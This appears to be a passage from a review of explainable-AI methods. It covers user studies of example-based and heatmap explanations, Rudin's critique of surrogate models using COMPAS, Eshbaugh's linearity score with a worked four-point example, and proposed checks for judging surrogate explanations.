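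The closest evidence on whether people can use such explanations comes from studies of nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to a new image in a network's internal features. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would correctly recognise photographs about baseball. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how correct a network's readings of handwritten digits were. From this last study, the table includes only the ratings of wrong readings, for which lower is better.

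| Study | Measure | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, everyday images | Correct judgements | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dog breeds | Correct judgements | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Glasgow and colleagues, last block | Correct predictions out of 20 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| Ford and colleagues, first experiment | Rating of wrong readings | 1.62 | 1.82 |
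| Ford and colleagues, second experiment | Rating of wrong readings | 1.24 | 1.40 |

The gains look smaller when compared with simple strategies. The baseball classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images, so someone who always predicted success would have scored 14. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the network had misclassified two thirds of the images in the pool, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, more than either group scored on dog breeds. The people who saw neighbours in the baseball study also became worse at recognising baseball themselves, from 98.9% accuracy before they saw any neighbours to 93.4% in the last block.

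Neighbours can also make a mistake look reasonable. If a network reads a 6 as a 0, the nearest neighbours of that 6 are zeros that look like sixes. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested another way of choosing examples with 98 people who judged classifications of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. People gave wrong classifications an average rating of 2.83 when they saw the network's nearest neighbours and 2.49 when they saw typical examples of the predicted class. Their ratings of correct classifications hardly differed. Typical examples therefore helped people find errors more than the examples most similar by the network's features did.

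Even a completely correct explanation may not help people understand a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would label curves. The classifier's label depended on whether one section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap was meant to mark that section, and the researchers varied how much of the marked area was in the right place.

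| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55%. Some people predicted the classifier well and still described the wrong pattern, so people too can match outputs without knowing the reasons for them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people predicted a classifier less well with uninformative explanations than with none.

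Explanations of Gaussian processes (GPs) have helped people, but with a different kind of task. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from settings that a GP-based optimiser recommended. People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. The round without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The explanations named the settings to change and gave a range for each. For the ostrich egg, the correct value was at the upper end of all three ranges, so people could succeed by following the advice without understanding the GP.

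A separate method had converted the GP into these ranges, so the participants never had to read the GP's formula. In *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024), teams of people and a GP-based optimiser also did better with explanations, in this case Shapley values. Both results suggest that people can use a GP with help, but neither shows that people can understand a GP on its own.

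### The same outputs for different reasons

A surrogate that fits well and that people understand may still give the wrong reasons for a model's predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race could match the model closely. Its explanation, that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be false.

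Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with other features. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed would settle such a dispute, but more test data from the same population would not, because it would contain the same correlations.

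Kernel surrogates can have this problem even when their outputs are identical. As the projected pseudo kernel showed, two sets of weights can give the same output for every possible input but attribute it to different training examples.

### What an average can hide

A surrogate can also miss the part of a network that makes it better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a linear surrogate $g$ matches a network $f$ with the linearity score,

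$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The score is 1 if the network's outputs are exactly linear in the inputs, and 0 if the best linear surrogate does no better than a constant.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the target is $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ and the network learns it perfectly. The best linear surrogate is $3x_1$.

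| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The mean squared difference is 1 and the variance of the network's output is 10, so the linearity score is 0.9. A linear model fitted directly to the target would also be $3x_1$. The surrogate therefore accounts for 90% of the network's variation but none of its advantage over a linear model. It also gives $x_2$ no importance, although flipping $x_2$ always changes the network's output by 2.

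A kernel machine can represent the product $x_1x_2$, but it can also lose a small component. The penalty in kernel ridge regression shrinks patterns with small eigenvalues, and if those patterns account for little of the variation, an average measure of fit barely changes.

Eshbaugh reports a stronger effect on medical insurance costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. A linear surrogate of the network had a linearity score of 0.92 but accounted for only 67% of the variance in costs.

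The last figure is suspiciously low. With least squares and plenty of data, the linear fit to the costs equals the linear fit to the network plus the linear fit to its errors. The surrogate's 11-point shortfall would then have to come from a linear pattern in those errors, which make up only 13% of the variance. Removing that pattern would raise the network's share from 87% to 98%, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that Eshbaugh fitted or scored the two linear models differently. The four-point example supports the main claim without this result.

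Another experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of homes by income and also tested on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well in the middle and highest groups, yet it was much less accurate than the network in one and more accurate in the other. Fidelity therefore did not show that the network had become unreliable. Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the lowest group to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour there. But the score divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so it would also fall if the predicted prices varied less in that group. The score could also be low if the network were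 perfectly linear among the poorest homes but had a different slope from the line fitted to the middle group.

A surrogate is meant to imitate the network, not predict house prices, so if the network is wrong, a faithful surrogate must be wrong too. This limits what the comparison with true prices can show about explanations. The limit doesn't apply to the four-point example, because the surrogate there is wrong about the network itself.

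### Should interpretable models replace surrogates?

Rudin concludes that people should not use surrogates to justify high-stakes decisions, and should instead build models they can read directly. If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong at least 10% of the time. She argues that users then cannot trust either model, and they also have two models to debug instead of one.

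Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, was about as accurate as a list of three rules that used only age, sex and the number of past offences. She acknowledges that interpretable models can be hard to compute and take expert knowledge to design, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret. She therefore suggests that a law could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

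One reply is that the network may be much more accurate. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data, and she accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision. She argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. But built-in explanations can be unfaithful too. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) that graph networks designed to explain themselves can give explanations unrelated to how they choose their labels.

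Another reply is that the network may already be in use. An outside auditor usually cannot replace it and may have access only to its outputs. A law about which models to deploy would not help the auditor find out how the existing one behaves.

The 10% of cases where the models disagree are also less of a problem than Rudin suggests, because anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs on each input and discard the explanation when the outputs differ. This check misses cases where the outputs match but the reasons differ. Rudin's proposal to call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations is useful for those cases. A surrogate can support the claim that, within a stated range of inputs, a network usually gives a certain label to a certain kind of image, but it doesn't show why.

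Rudin also argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then have to be interpretable already. The path kernel is a counterexample to the last step, since it reproduces a network's outputs exactly but is no easier to read than the network. In practice, people have to simplify a model to make it readable, and Kumar and Ahuja (2026) say in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that simplifying inevitably makes an explanation less faithful.

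### Changing the network instead of imitating it

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Nanda and colleagues did this by removing the key frequencies from their modular addition network. Such a test is better evidence about causes than a close fit, because it would fail if the network used another method.

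Interventions can be ambiguous too. A common method copies activations along chosen directions from one input and inserts them while the network processes another. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can change the output by switching on a pathway the network does not normally use, so the chosen directions only seem to explain its behaviour. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that by this standard even intuitive, desirable explanations count as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. This dispute is about how to interpret a successful intervention, whereas a surrogate that has only matched outputs has not been tested by intervention at all.

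A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs makes testable predictions about how the network will respond to a changed input, but none about any particular component inside it. If the surrogate has one term per training example, it may also suggest how the network would behave if trained without some of those examples, which can be tested too.

### Checks for a surrogate explanation

The surrogate should first fit the network on the inputs that matter, such as rare cases or deliberately altered images. A random sample may contain hardly any of them. If the two models agree on all of $n$ such inputs, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 inputs.

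The explanation should also stay roughly the same when someone refits the surrogate to the same network with a different random seed or another reasonable kernel. If the most important examples or features change while the fit stays equally close, the explanation depends on the fitting method. Changes between separately trained networks are harder to interpret, because those networks may work differently. Stability alone is not enough. In the four-point example, every well-fitted linear surrogate would imply that $x_2$ doesn't matter.

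The most demanding check is to predict the result of an experiment before running it. For input features, this means changing a feature while keeping the input realistic, then comparing the network's response with the surrogate's prediction. In the four-point example, flipping $x_2$ exposes the mistake. For training examples, it means retraining the network without them several times, because results vary randomly between runs, and comparing the results with those from removing a random group of the same size. The experiment has to match the claim, because a surrogate that correctly predicts how a network responds to an edited photograph may still be wrong about which training photographs led to that response.
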